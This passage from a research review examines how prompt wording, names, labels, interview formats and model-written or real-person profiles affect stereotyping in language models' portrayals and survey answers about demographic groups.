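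The label and form-field prompts in the table both contain the word "Hispanic", but OLMo-2-32B almost always switched language for "Think of a Hispanic woman" and almost never for a person whose race/ethnicity was "Hispanic". The word's effect depended on its grammatical setting, so the mention of the group cannot be the whole cause of the switch.

Language switching also distorts the other measures. "Mi", "que" and "hombre" are marked words for Hispanic men because some of their portrayals are in Spanish. When a surname replaces the label, these words disappear along with the Spanish, so the marked-word count falls even if the English portrayals have not changed.

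### Why the 2023 wordings made no difference

*Marked Personas* found no significant differences in top words across its six wordings, but these differed mainly in the length of the instruction and in whether the model wrote in the first person or about somebody else. All six used a group label as the cue, and none was an interview, so the finding does not necessarily conflict with the results above.

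Lutz and colleagues also found little difference between direct and third-person prompts, so the two studies agree where they overlap. Their alternative phrasings, such as "Act as a…" instead of "You are a…", significantly changed the number of marked words in only one model, by 1.5 words. The 2023 study had just 15 portrayals per group for each wording, so it could have detected only large differences. Its result supports pooling similar prompts that all contain a label, but it doesn't apply to prompts that use names or interviews.

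### Survey answers and the size of the model

A prompt that removes stereotypes might also remove real differences between groups. To check, Lutz and colleagues had the models answer 100 questions from American opinion surveys as members of eight groups. They compared the probability the models gave each answer option with the share of actual respondents who chose it, again using the Wasserstein distance. A lower distance means a closer match, and random answers scored 0.25.

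OLMo-2-7B had the closest match, with an average distance of 0.12 for interviews with a label or a form field and 0.14 for every other type of prompt, including interviews with a name. The interview format significantly improved the match in four of the five models, while names had little effect. The match was best for Black respondents and worst for White respondents, the reverse of what the free-text results might suggest.

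Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B did worse than random answers under most prompts. Llama-3.3-70B was good at picking the option that most members of a group had chosen, but it scored badly because in 88 percent of cases it gave a single option a probability above 0.999. If 60 percent of a group answer yes and 40 percent no, a model that always answers yes has the majority right, but 40 percent of its answers would have to change to match the group, which gives a distance of 0.40. A model that splits its answers evenly has a distance of only 0.10, so it scores better even though it favors neither option.

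The same two models also had the most marked words and the least variety in their free text, and OLMo-2-7B again had the best results. Skewed probabilities may be part of the reason, since a model that strongly prefers one continuation will repeat it, but they cannot explain why the preferred continuation is "resilience".

The evidence is too weak to conclude that small models portray people better. The set contains only two pairs of models from the same family, and Gemma-3-27B, one of the two worst, is smaller than OLMo-2-32B. The researchers also sampled each model with the settings its developer recommended, so differences in temperature could explain apparent differences in variety. And a small model may produce fewer stereotypes because the cue has less effect on its output.

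### What a surname tells a model

Lutz and colleagues recommend interviews and describe names as useful but "ethically fraught". In their own data, a model given "Jeanbaptiste", a surname common among Black Americans relative to other groups, described a 35-year-old history enthusiast from Paris. The portrayal contains no stereotypes about Black Americans because the model didn't describe a Black American.

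Of the ten surnames for Black people, Jeanbaptiste, Pierrelouis, Jeanlouis and Desir are typical of Haitian families, and Diallo, Kamara, Bah and Mensah of West African ones. Only Smalls and Gadson suggest a family that has been in the United States for generations. The names for Middle Eastern people include Khan, which is most common in South Asia. Replacing "a Black woman" with "Ms. Diallo" therefore changes the likely family history as well as the type of cue. If the named prompts produce fewer marked words, the reason may simply be that the ten names evoke different places.

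Names also suggest social class. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) varied only the name in otherwise identical job applications, loan requests and medical cases. When they tested how the names came across, the intended race was recognized almost perfectly, but perceived social class was closely correlated with it. They conclude that any effect of a name is a response to everything the name suggests. First names also suggest age, because they go in and out of fashion.

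Tokenization can also confound comparisons between names that signal different groups. A common name may be a single token, while a rarer one is split into several. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) compared first names matched for their social associations and found that models' vocabularies still supported some better than others. The difference was visible in the models' internal processing and could affect their output.

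Gender is even harder to convey by name. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) surveys the validity problems and ethical concerns involved in inferring such attributes from names. No first name reliably indicates that someone is nonbinary, which is why Lutz and colleagues used titles. But "Mx." is close to a label, so their name prompts for nonbinary people combined a hint about race with a fairly explicit statement about gender.

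### Less stereotyping or less recognition

The main doubt about names is whether they lead a model to describe the group more fairly or only signal the group less clearly. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They attached cues about the user's race and gender to requests for advice on health, salaries and the law. The cues were first names, explicit labels, African American English and earlier conversations. They then gave the models the same prompts and asked them to classify the user as Black, White or unknown.

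| Cue for a Black user | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | almost 0% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | almost 0% |

Each percentage is the share of prompts for which the model classified the user as Black. The ranges for first names cover three lists of names. OLMo-2-7B, the model with the best results in the study by Lutz and colleagues, classified nearly every user with a Black-associated name as White. With no cue, OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B also guessed White almost every time, whereas GPT-5.2 answered that the race was unknown.

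In GPT-5.2's salary recommendations, the race that the model inferred was associated with a difference of $1,239, while the race that the researchers had cued was associated with a difference of $238, which was not statistically significant. A name that a model does not connect with a group will therefore tend to produce small differences between groups, whatever the model associates with that group.

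This fits the results of the classifier that Lutz and colleagues trained to recognize each group's portrayals. For OLMo-2-7B's self-descriptions of White men, their regression predicts an accuracy of about 96 percent when the prompt is direct and labels the group, and about 93 percent when it is an interview and indicates the group with a name. The second figure is no better than always answering that the description isn't of a White man, so the descriptions written under that prompt may contain very little that identifies the group.

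Other evidence suggests the opposite. The study of advice used the first names of users, whereas a request to imagine Ms. Garcia makes her identity more relevant to the reply. In Morla and colleagues' test, full names conveyed race almost perfectly. Models very likely recognize Garcia, Rodriguez and Hernandez as Hispanic names, yet these names produced no replies in Spanish. Still, a model that can identify a name when asked may not use that knowledge while it writes.

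Names may reduce marked words only because they convey less about the group. That is less likely to explain the effect of form fields and interviews, because most of these prompts state the group outright and still reduce marked words. In OLMo-2-7B, interviews that stated the group also brought survey answers closer to the group's own, but interviews that used names did not, as one would expect if the interview format helps and names leave out information. But answers can move closer to a group's just by becoming less extreme, so a researcher would also have to check whether they moved just as close to everyone else's.

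Several experiments could separate the two explanations for names:

- Ask the model for the race and gender of each named person, and compare the portrayals of those it identifies with the portrayals of those it doesn't. If stereotypes stay rare among the people it identifies, weak recognition isn't the cause.
- Collect portrayals from a prompt with neither a name nor a label. If the name portrayals cannot be told apart from these, the model has ignored the group.
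- Give the name and the label together. If "Ms. Garcia, a Hispanic woman" is as stereotyped as "a Hispanic woman", the benefit came from leaving the label out.
- Compare the portrayals with texts by members of several groups. A more accurate portrayal of Black women should move closer to what Black women write than to what White women write.

Wang and colleagues found that names in the prompt often brought models' answers closer to those of Black participants. This only partly meets the last test, because a bland answer may move closer to everyone's.

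### When the cue describes the user

Similar problems arise when a chatbot has information about the person it is talking to. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues for a user's gender, race or age in seven models, including GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Four of the cues were a name or a label, each placed in either the user's message or the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). The other two were an earlier conversation written by a real user and one generated by a model. The tasks included giving medical and legal advice, judging who was at fault in a quarrel and writing about political issues, and the models produced about 10.5 million responses.

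The choice of cue can change a model's answers for a particular group even when the results under different cues are highly correlated. Across questions, the results under any two cues had correlations between 0.91 and 0.96. These correlations mostly reflect differences between the questions. A software engineer will get a higher salary recommendation than a shop assistant under every cue, and a shift of a few thousand dollars for one group barely changes that order. For salary questions, all the correlations were above 0.98, yet models recommended up to $5,000 more to older users when the prompt stated their age, and not under the other cues.

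Weeber and colleagues tested whether answers differed between groups in 24 combinations of a task with gender, race or age. Labels in the user's message led to significant group differences in 20 combinations, while names in the system prompt did so in only 1. Each cue had the same number of variations, so sample size cannot explain this gap. Conversations written by real users, the most natural of the six cues, led to differences in 9 combinations. At least one other cue produced exactly the same differences in only 2 of those 9.

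The type of cue could also change the direction of the difference between Black and White users. In the quarrels and the political writing, labels often reversed the pattern that earlier conversations had produced. Tonneau and colleagues saw such reversals for race in eight of their nine combinations of model and task. An audit that used a single cue would have found a different direction from the majority of cues 32 percent of the time. In their data, answers differed less between Black and White users with the same type of cue than between users of the same race with different types of cue.

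Weeber and colleagues suggest that models respond to an explicit label as if it were a request to adapt the answer. Someone who mentions being 60 before asking about a salary presumably thinks it relevant. This is Grice's argument again, and it applies more strongly to a persona prompt, where the purpose of the label is to shape the answer. A user's race should not affect the advice they get, so group differences in advice also have a different meaning from differences between imagined people. Both studies recommend testing several cues, because a result obtained with one may not hold for another.

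A cue can change an answer through its grammar or length even when the model makes no measurable inference about race. OLMo-2-7B never classified the writers of African American English as Black, but its advice changed more with that dialect than any other model's did. Tonneau and colleagues also found that the reading level of the prompt predicted the answers in every model and task.

### System prompts and the language of the prompt

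Studies disagree about where in the prompt a demographic cue has the most influence. Weeber and colleagues found stronger effects in the user's message than in the system prompt, perhaps because the message comes later. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, found the opposite in six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They told each model which of 50 groups the user belonged to and asked it to write 200 words about each group. For each group described, they measured the gap in negativity between the most and least negative descriptions written for different users. The average gap was usually larger when the user's group was given in the system prompt. The difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and zero for GPT-4o mini.

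The cues in the system prompt and the user's message differed in wording as well as position. The user's message simply stated the identity, as in "I am a Christian", while the system prompt named the group and added an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". Such an instruction encourages a model to exaggerate the identity and could account for much of the difference in results. When one system prompt identified the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro discussed organ transplants in imitation slang ("A'ight, so we talkin' 'bout organ transplants"). It replied in standard English when the same information was in the user's message.

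The effect of the persona prompt's position on portrayals is harder to predict. Lutz and colleagues put every persona prompt in the user's message because most earlier studies had done so. They expect that a system prompt would keep models in their role more reliably. To test whether it would also make the portrayals more stereotyped, researchers could put the same words in each position and compare the results.

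Studies of prompt language also need to change one thing at a time. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) gave a model called JEV a survey of cultural values in English and Arabic, with Saudi and American personas. The contrast between the two nationalities weakened in Arabic, mainly because of the wording of the survey items, which accounted for 29.5 points. Translating the persona description accounted for only 3.9. Arabic items without a persona did not move the answers towards the Saudi pattern, so the language did not substitute for naming the country. The study used only one translation, so it could not separate the effect of Arabic from the effect of the translator's choices.

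Asking a model to answer as a native speaker of a language does not produce the same advice as having it write in that language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared the two methods on 600 questions about personal relationships, using eight models and 13 language conditions. Answers written in the language itself were then translated. The native-speaker personas often used more words about friendliness and social ties, but their advice was less concrete and less practically helpful. When the models had to choose a course of action, the personas more often recommended confronting the other person.

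## How the subject asked about and added detail change the portrayal

A researcher can also give the imagined person something to talk about other than their group, either by asking for the person's view on a subject, such as cars or the minimum wage, or by telling the model more about who the person is.

### A test for caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) examines forum comments that GPT-4 wrote about how to read guitar music. When the prompt said that a nonbinary person had posted the comment, one result praised music as a way to "express myself in a way that transcends the limits of gender". When the prompt said that a man had posted it, GPT-4 wrote about a guide's clear, step-by-step explanations. The paper calls a reply like the nonbinary person's a caricature.

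By their definition, a caricature is a reply that differs recognizably from the default reply (what the model writes on the subject when the prompt names no group) and exaggerates the group's supposed traits at the expense of the subject. A recognizable difference is not enough, because members of different groups do hold different views on some subjects. For example, a conservative's comment on taxes can differ from everyone else's while still addressing taxes.

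Previously, researchers mostly judged imagined respondents by whether they reproduced the results of human studies or whether readers found them believable. Reproducing published results is limited evidence because the model may have memorized them and because most come from multiple-choice questions. Believability is a poor guide because people more readily accept stereotypes about groups they have little contact with.

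The test for caricature needs three sets of texts. For a nonbinary person commenting on cars, the prompts are:

- "A nonbinary person posted the following comment on cars to an online forum", which produces the texts to be tested.
- "A person posted the following comment on cars to an online forum", which names no group (the default person).
- "A nonbinary person posted the following comment to an online forum", which names no subject (the default subject).

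The test first checks whether a classifier can distinguish the tested texts from the default person's. The classifier uses sentence embeddings. It is trained on 80 percent of the texts and then sorts the remaining 20 percent. The two groups of texts are the same size, so guessing would be right half the time. If the classifier does no better than that, the texts cannot be caricatures and the test stops.

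If it does better, the next step is to measure exaggeration. Cheng and colleagues use the *Fightin' Words* formula to find the words that separate the texts with no subject from the texts with no group. For a nonbinary person, the group words include "gender" and "identity". For a subject such as dressing for a funeral, the subject words include "deceased" and "dark". Each word gets a vector, the average embedding of the sentences that contain it. The difference between the two averages gives an axis that runs from the subject words to the group words:

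**v** = (average vector of the group words) − (average vector of the subject words)

The cosine similarity between a text and **v** shows how far the text leans towards the group words. If *c*(tested), *c*(person) and *c*(group) are the average similarities of the tested texts, the default person's texts and the texts with no subject, then

exaggeration = [*c*(tested) − *c*(person)]/[*c*(group) − *c*(person)]

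Suppose that the default person's comments on cars have an average similarity of −0.20, and a nonbinary person's comments on no particular topic average 0.30. If the nonbinary person's comments on cars average 0.10, the score is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6, which places them 60% of the way from an ordinary comment about cars to a general statement about being nonbinary. If each comment instead mentioned the writer's gender once and then turned to fuel consumption, the average might be −0.15 and the score only 0.1. One mention of gender is probably enough for the classifier to recognize either set of comments, so the exaggeration score is needed to tell them apart.

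### General subjects and specific ones

Cheng and colleagues ran the test on GPT-4 with fifteen personas: five racial or ethnic groups, three genders, three political leanings, three ages and the plain "person". They used 30 subjects, each in a general and a more specific version, such as "abortion" and "should abortion be legal?". Half came from the how-to website WikiHow and half from ProCon.org, which lists public controversies. GPT-4 wrote 100 comments for every combination.

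The classifier recognized every group better than chance, though it had some difficulty with men and women. Exaggeration was greatest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative people. It was greater for general subjects than for specific ones, and for uncontroversial subjects than for controversial ones. The five subjects with the most caricature were health, philosophy and religion, education and communications, relationships, and finance and business.

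To examine specificity more closely, the researchers took health, the highest-scoring subject, and narrowed it in steps. One series went from "health" to "mental health", then to things to do for mental health, and then to "What is the best thing you did for your mental health?". The last version placed the same question in "a very dark period". Exaggeration fell as the wording became more specific. Some fall was likely anyway, because the series began with the highest-scoring subject. The comparison across the 30 pairs doesn't have this problem, and it shows the same pattern.

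A likely reason is that "health" leaves the model to decide what the comment is about, so the group label becomes the most specific thing in the prompt. A question about a dark period gives it a situation to write about. This would also explain why, in the study by Wang and colleagues, the named identity made little difference when models judged or reworded a particular message. But a specific subject does not guarantee a relevant reply. When the subject was "How to read guitar music", GPT-4 still discussed gender.

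Cheng and colleagues also used an interview format, in which the prompt introduced the person ("I am…") and then asked one of 30 contentious questions from American opinion surveys, without answer options. The classifier was right more than 95 percent of the time for every group. Exaggeration was about as high as for the specific subjects on the forum, and it was highest for nonbinary, Hispanic, 80-year-old, conservative and Middle Eastern people. When the researchers swapped the two sets of subjects between the formats, the differences between subjects persisted. Specificity therefore seems to matter independently of the format.

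In a further experiment, simulated Republican and Democratic Twitter users wrote about 16 public figures and 14 social or political groups. Exaggeration was greater for Republicans than for Democrats, and greater for subjects such as racial groups than for named individuals. Among the public figures, it was lowest for Anthony Fauci, the only non-politician.

### Stereotypes that the score misses

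Portrayals of women and Asian people had low exaggeration scores, which surprised the researchers. They found that portrayals with low scores could still contain stereotypes. When GPT-4 wrote forum comments by "a woman" with no subject given, it produced reviews of vacuum cleaners. One said that the new machine "has made my cleaning routine so much easier and efficient". Comments by other imagined people did not dwell on housework.

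The way the axis was built helps explain the low score. The group words for women included "vacuum", "cleaner", "suction" and "skin", and those for men included "laptop", "battery" and "performance", because these words were common in comments written without a set subject. For a woman writing about holidays, the axis therefore runs from holiday words to vacuum-cleaner words. Her comment would score high only if it resembled a product review, while a comment about cooking for the whole family could score close to zero. The score cannot detect the stereotypes in these group words because they are built into the scale.

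This explanation does not account for the low score for Asian people, whose group words included "cultures" and "stereotypes". GPT-4 may actually have kept to the subject more often when describing them.

The choice of default also matters. If the model treats men as the default gender, its "person" is probably already a man, so a man's comments will resemble the default ones. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and present the absence of caricature as necessary but not sufficient for a good simulation.

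The scores are for GPT-4 as it was in 2023, but the test is still in use. Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it in *Shachi* as one of ten benchmark tasks for simulated people.

### Profiles that a model writes itself

A fuller description of the person might give the model something other than the group to write about, as a specific subject may. The shortest description is just a label, which a researcher can extend to a list of attributes, such as age, income and education, or to a life story. Often a model supplies the extra detail. In *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), for example, one type of prompt contains a backstory written by Gemini Flash. That model receives a name, age, gender, education and occupation, and adds five or six statements about the person's personality, routines, hobbies and relationships.

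Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what happens as a model writes more of the profile. They compared four types:

- Census profiles contain only attributes such as age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data on how these occur together. No model is involved.
- Objective profiles add facts such as income, education and occupation, which a model picks from fixed categories.
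- Subjective profiles add open-ended entries such as political affiliation and leisure preferences, in the model's own words.
- Descriptive profiles are free prose, which a model writes from the census attributes.

The researchers generated about a million profiles with six open models. They had models answer questions as these people, including how they would vote in the American presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. The census profiles came closest to the real results, and the simulated voters moved further left as models wrote more of the profile. With descriptive profiles written by Llama 3.1 70B, the Democratic candidate won every state in the simulated 2024 election. The leftward shift also appeared for 2016 and 2020, although the models had probably seen those results in training. It persisted when one model wrote the profiles and another answered as the voters.

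With more model-written detail, the imagined Americans also increasingly preferred a more expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, the humanities to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. There were no human answers to these questions for comparison, so it is unclear whether the shifts made the portrayal less accurate.

The drift may come from the tone of the profiles, which became more positive and more subjective as the model wrote more. The descriptive profiles were full of words such as "love", "proud", "family", "community" and "heritage", and Li and colleagues noticed that words about hardship or bad experiences were absent. "Proud" and "heritage" also appeared in GPT-3.5's portrayals of several racial groups in 2022. Not every model drifts in the same direction, however. Yi-34B, a Chinese chat model, leaned clearly to the right.

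### Why invented detail adds so little

A little probability theory shows why a model-written profile cannot do much good on average. If *g* is the group, *d* a possible profile and *a* an answer, the chance of the answer is

*P*(*a* | *g*) = Σ *P*(*d* | *g*) *P*(*a* | *d*, *g*)

where the sum runs over all profiles. Writing a profile first splits the calculation into two steps, but both steps use what the model already associates with the group.

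In an invented example, a model estimates that 70 percent of a group attend church, and that 75 percent of the churchgoers and 25 percent of the others would say yes to some question. Its overall share of yes answers is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 60 percent. If it writes profiles that match these estimates, 70 percent of them will mention church and the overall share of yes answers will still be 60 percent. The imagined people now differ from one another, which may be useful, but the picture of the group is no more accurate.

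In practice, a model is likely to write the typical profile too often. If 95 percent of its profiles mention church, the share of yes answers rises to about 73 percent, because the profiles have turned a tendency into a near-certainty. If only half of the real group attend church, profiles taken from real members would bring the share down to 50 percent. They would correct the model's mistaken idea of who belongs to the group, but not a mistaken idea of how churchgoers answer.

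Readers can easily mistake a plausible profile for an informative one. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues for more detailed profiles, but also reports that age, gender and occupation alone were enough for a model to produce characters with distinctive personalities. The paper compares the model to a detective who infers a suspect's traits from very few clues. However, the model has no real person to check its inferences against, so a distinctive character may be wrong about the person or group it stands for.

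Adding attributes can make imagined people more alike, even though their profiles then differ in more ways. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) started with profiles that gave only age and gender, then added education, decision style and background. They had models answer questions as each person, averaged the activations of the model's last layer over the answers, and measured the distance between every two people. In the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance fell from 14.4 to 5.9 as attributes were added. Rewording the profiles hardly changed the distances, and length alone did not explain the fall.

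Instruction tuning increased this contraction from about 35 to 59 percent in a Qwen model and from 29 to 55 percent in a Llama model. The distances describe the models' internal states, and two similar states can still produce different words. But in the models' answers to questions about politics, moral dilemmas and website design, pairs of groups that disagreed strongly in real life were not reliably further apart than other pairs. The correlation between real disagreement and disagreement in the models' answers ranged from −0.37 to 0.30.

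Bhattacharyya and colleagues also used the profiles to predict whether companies' social media posts would get high or low engagement. Predictions based on profiles with only an age and a gender were right 61.8 percent of the time on average. Those based on profiles of each brand's ideal customers, which GPT-5.2 wrote using web searches, were right 52.7 percent of the time. The comparison puts the fuller profiles at some disadvantage, because a brand's ideal customers are not a cross-section of everyone who sees its posts, but the extra detail clearly did not make up for that.

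The choice of attributes also mattered. Education and gender tended to keep the imagined people distinct and their answers closer to those of real people, while political identity and income often made the results worse when combined with other attributes. Adding an attribute therefore does not always make the portrayal more realistic, and its effect can depend on the other attributes in the prompt.

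### Life stories without a label

Some model-written life stories do improve the match with people. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) collected about 10,000 of them from base models, which have had no instruction tuning. They used open-ended prompts, such as "Tell me about yourself", that named no group. In one story, a person in their sixties recalls growing up hungry in the backwoods with a mother who spent food money on roses at 29 cents a stem.

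Nobody has told the model who this person is, so the researchers find out afterwards. They put demographic questions to the model after each story and record the probability of every answer. To stand in for a real survey respondent, they choose a story whose teller is likely to share the respondent's traits. The weight of a match is the product of the probabilities:

*w* = *P*(trait 1) × *P*(trait 2) × … × *P*(trait *k*)

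If a story's teller has a 0.8 probability of being a woman, 0.9 of being over 60 and 0.5 of having no degree, the story's weight for a woman over 60 without a degree is the product of the three, 0.36. The respondent's actual traits are then added to the story, and the model answers the survey.

Moon and colleagues compared these matched stories with a short biography assembled by fixed rules and with a list of questions and answers about the same traits. They also tried stories that the model wrote after being given the respondent's demographics. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and real people's answers on three American surveys, so lower is better.

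| Model and survey | Rule-based biography | Question-and-answer list | Story written to order | Matched story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, food and medicine | 0.254 | 0.238 | 0.244 | 0.227 |
| Llama-3-70B, politics | 0.348 | 0.371 | 0.419 | 0.313 |
| Llama-3-70B, AI and human enhancement | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.302 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, food and medicine | 0.260 | 0.347 | 0.236 | 0.247 |
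| Mixtral-8x22B, politics | 0.359 | 0.429 | 0.378 | 0.392 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, AI and human enhancement | 0.237 | 0.395 | 0.215 | 0.320 |

With Llama, the matched stories were always closest to real answers, and stories written to order were furthest from them on the political survey. With Mixtral, stories written to order did better than matched ones, and the plain biography did best on the political survey. The differences were mostly small, and each survey contributed only six to eight questions. Every method's answers were much further from the real ones than two random halves of the real respondents were from each other (0.06 to 0.09).

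A control experiment shows that the content of the story matters. When the researchers attached respondents' traits to randomly chosen stories, the distance on the food and medicine survey was 0.270 for Llama and 0.274 for Mixtral. Both figures are worse than those for the plain biography, so using a story about the wrong sort of person was worse than using no story.

In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) made the stories longer. A base model answered a series of open interview questions with its earlier answers in its context, and a second model rejected answers that contradicted the story or made no sense. This produced about 40,000 stories averaging 2,500 tokens.

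The tests asked how Americans see their own party and the other one, because insiders and outsiders answer such questions differently. A model that only copies what outsiders say about Democrats should therefore fail. On one measure, the real gap between how Democrats and Republicans rate Democrats was 1.63 scale points. With Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was 0.23 when the prompt used a question-and-answer list, 0.38 with a short life story and 0.76 with a long one. Long stories usually did best in the other base models too, but they still understated the real hostility by a wide margin.

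The distance from real answers fell as the average model-written story grew from about 600 words to 2,100. Rejecting contradictory answers reduced the distance by 41 percent for Democrats and 54 percent for Republicans. These large improvements seem to conflict with the drift that Li and colleagues found.

The most likely explanation is that a model given a label draws on only part of what it has learned. Base models are trained on vast numbers of people's accounts of their own lives, and a story that starts without a label can follow any of them. It can combine circumstances and opinions that occur together in real accounts, including some that don't fit a stereotype. In the profiles that Li and colleagues studied, an instruction-tuned model started from the group and inferred what such a person would be like. Moon and colleagues consider instruction-tuned models completely unsuitable for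 writing life stories because these models give short, evasive answers in a single helpful voice.

The invented stories still depend on the model's associations. The model also guesses who is telling each story, which can reintroduce stereotypes. If it attributes most stories of hardship to Black women, those stories will represent Black women in the survey. The method is still in use. *Anamnesis* (2026), an open-source platform, generates such stories, balances them by demographics and collects answers to any set of questions.

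### Detail from real people

A real person's account can contain facts that a model would not have guessed. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured how much such facts help. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also wrote a brief paragraph about themselves and filled in surveys.

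Claude then predicted each participant's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, and their scores on five personality traits. The researchers removed questions that the interview or the other survey items had effectively covered. Participants answered again two weeks later, which shows how consistent their own answers are.

| What the model received | Survey answers predicted correctly | Correlation with personality scores |
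|---|---|---|
| Demographic attributes | 60.4% | 0.73 |
| The person's own short paragraph | 59.7% | 0.75 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.82 |
| Interview transcript | 69.4% | 0.83 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 |

Always choosing the most common answer to each survey question would have been right 59.3 percent of the time. A list of demographic attributes therefore gave the model almost no useful information about an individual's opinions. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) similarly found that removing demographic and personality data from a profile had no consistent effect on how closely models' opinions matched people's.

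The short paragraph did not help with the survey, even though its details were real. What people choose to say about themselves in a few sentences may have little to do with whether they trust the courts. With a random 80 percent of the interview removed, which would leave about 1,300 words on average, the transcript still gave an accuracy of 67.1 percent. A bullet-point summary of the whole interview gave 68.7 percent, so the benefit came mainly from the facts rather than the person's way of speaking.

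Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained explicit answers to about one in ten survey questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The model still uses general knowledge to make this kind of inference, but it starts from a fact about the person rather than from their demographic group.

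To test whether the model relied on stereotypes, the study also compared each simulated person's answers with those of the real person and with a prediction based only on age, gender, race, ideology and party. With the short paragraph, the model's answers were 15.6 percentage points closer to the demographic prediction than to the real person's answers. With both the interview and the survey answers, they were 3.6 points closer to the real person's. The fuller material also restored some of the missing variety, raising the standard deviation of the simulated answers from 70 to 87 percent of the participants'.

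In economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, predictions based on the interview were no more accurate than those based on demographic attributes. The simulated players stayed closer to the choice that maximizes earnings than people did. The study's results make it plausible that an interview transcript would keep a self-description from filling up with words like "heritage" and "resilience", but the study tested only fixed answers and choices, not self-descriptions.

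### Profiles built from people's values

Two-hour interviews are expensive, and a few well-chosen answers from each person may be enough to represent a whole population. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) uses real respondents' answers to ten questions from the World Values Survey, which covers attitudes to matters such as religion, authority and family in many countries. A model turned each possible answer into one sentence beginning with "You". Each respondent's profile consists of the sentences that match their ten answers, and the profiles of a sample of respondents from a country, such as Ghana or Japan, represent that country.

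The researchers used these profiles to predict each country's average answers to other questions in the same survey. They chose nine countries and territories with very different values, including Moldova, Jordan and Iceland, and added the United Kingdom. The models included versions of GPT 5.4, Gemini 3 and Gemma 4. For most combinations of model and country, the value profiles produced smaller errors than prompts that named only the country or listed demographic attributes. The errors shrank most for countries that probably supply little of the models' training text, such as Ghana. Adding nationality to a profile that already described someone's values made only a modest difference.

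The way a profile presents real information also matters. *Pay What LLM Wants* (2025) uses one type of prompt that lists a participant's 65 survey answers and another that contains a biography GPT-4o wrote from those answers. Abels and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that profiles written as sentences worked much better than the raw questions and answers.

The best sentences also limited what the model would infer. A person who opposes homosexuality may not be conservative in other respects, and one who voted may not care much about politics. Predictions were significantly better when the instructions for writing the sentences said to discourage such unwarranted conclusions than when the sentences only conveyed the answer. So even with real information in the prompt, a model fills in the rest of the person from its own associations.

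Value profiles did not solve the problem of variety. The predicted answers remained much less spread out than real ones, so the researchers corrected them afterwards. A higher temperature spreads answers out, but on a numbered scale it also moves the average. Their correction adds a factor that moves it back:

*q*ₖ ∝ *p*ₖ^(1/*T*) exp(β*r*ₖ)

Here *p*ₖ is the model's probability for option *k*, *r*ₖ is the option's number on the scale, *T* is the temperature, and β takes the value that keeps the average unchanged. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 5, 90, 3 and 2 percent to options 1 to 4 on a scale, for an average of 2.02. A temperature of 2 alone changes the probabilities to about 15, 64, 12 and 10 percent and raises the average to 2.16. With the β correction, they become about 19, 65, 9 and 6 percent, which returns the average to 2.02.

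The corrected answers matched the spread of real answers much more closely, including on questions not used to choose the temperature. But the method requires a numbered scale and real answers for estimating the right amount of spread. It can't be used on a paragraph of self-description, where more variety would have to come from differences in content.

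## What the portrayals show about the model

A model that repeatedly describes imagined Black women as resilient may also associate the word with Black women in other tasks, such as grading an essay or reading a medical note, or it may use the word only when asked for a portrayal. Word counts cannot distinguish between these possibilities because they measure responses to one kind of request, so any claim about how the model represents a group in general is an inference.

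One reason to interpret portrayals cautiously is that a model can contain more information about a group than they show. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three base models and their post-trained versions, which developers had trained further as assistants, on 59 questions about the economy from an American opinion survey. In one task, the models answered in their own words as members of a group, such as Republicans or Protestants, and another model matched the replies to the survey's answer options. In the other task, the tested models estimated what share of the group would choose each option.

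| Model | Error when speaking as members | Error when estimating the group's answers | Size of group differences when speaking (real = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.457 | 0.492 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.703 | 0.422 | 2.24 |
| Olmo-3-7B, base | 0.415 | 0.605 | 0.66 |
| Olmo-3-7B, post-trained | 0.573 | 0.603 | 2.01 |
| Olmo-3-32B, base | 0.443 | 0.460 | 0.70 |
| Olmo-3-32B, post-trained | 0.643 | 0.347 | 2.06 |

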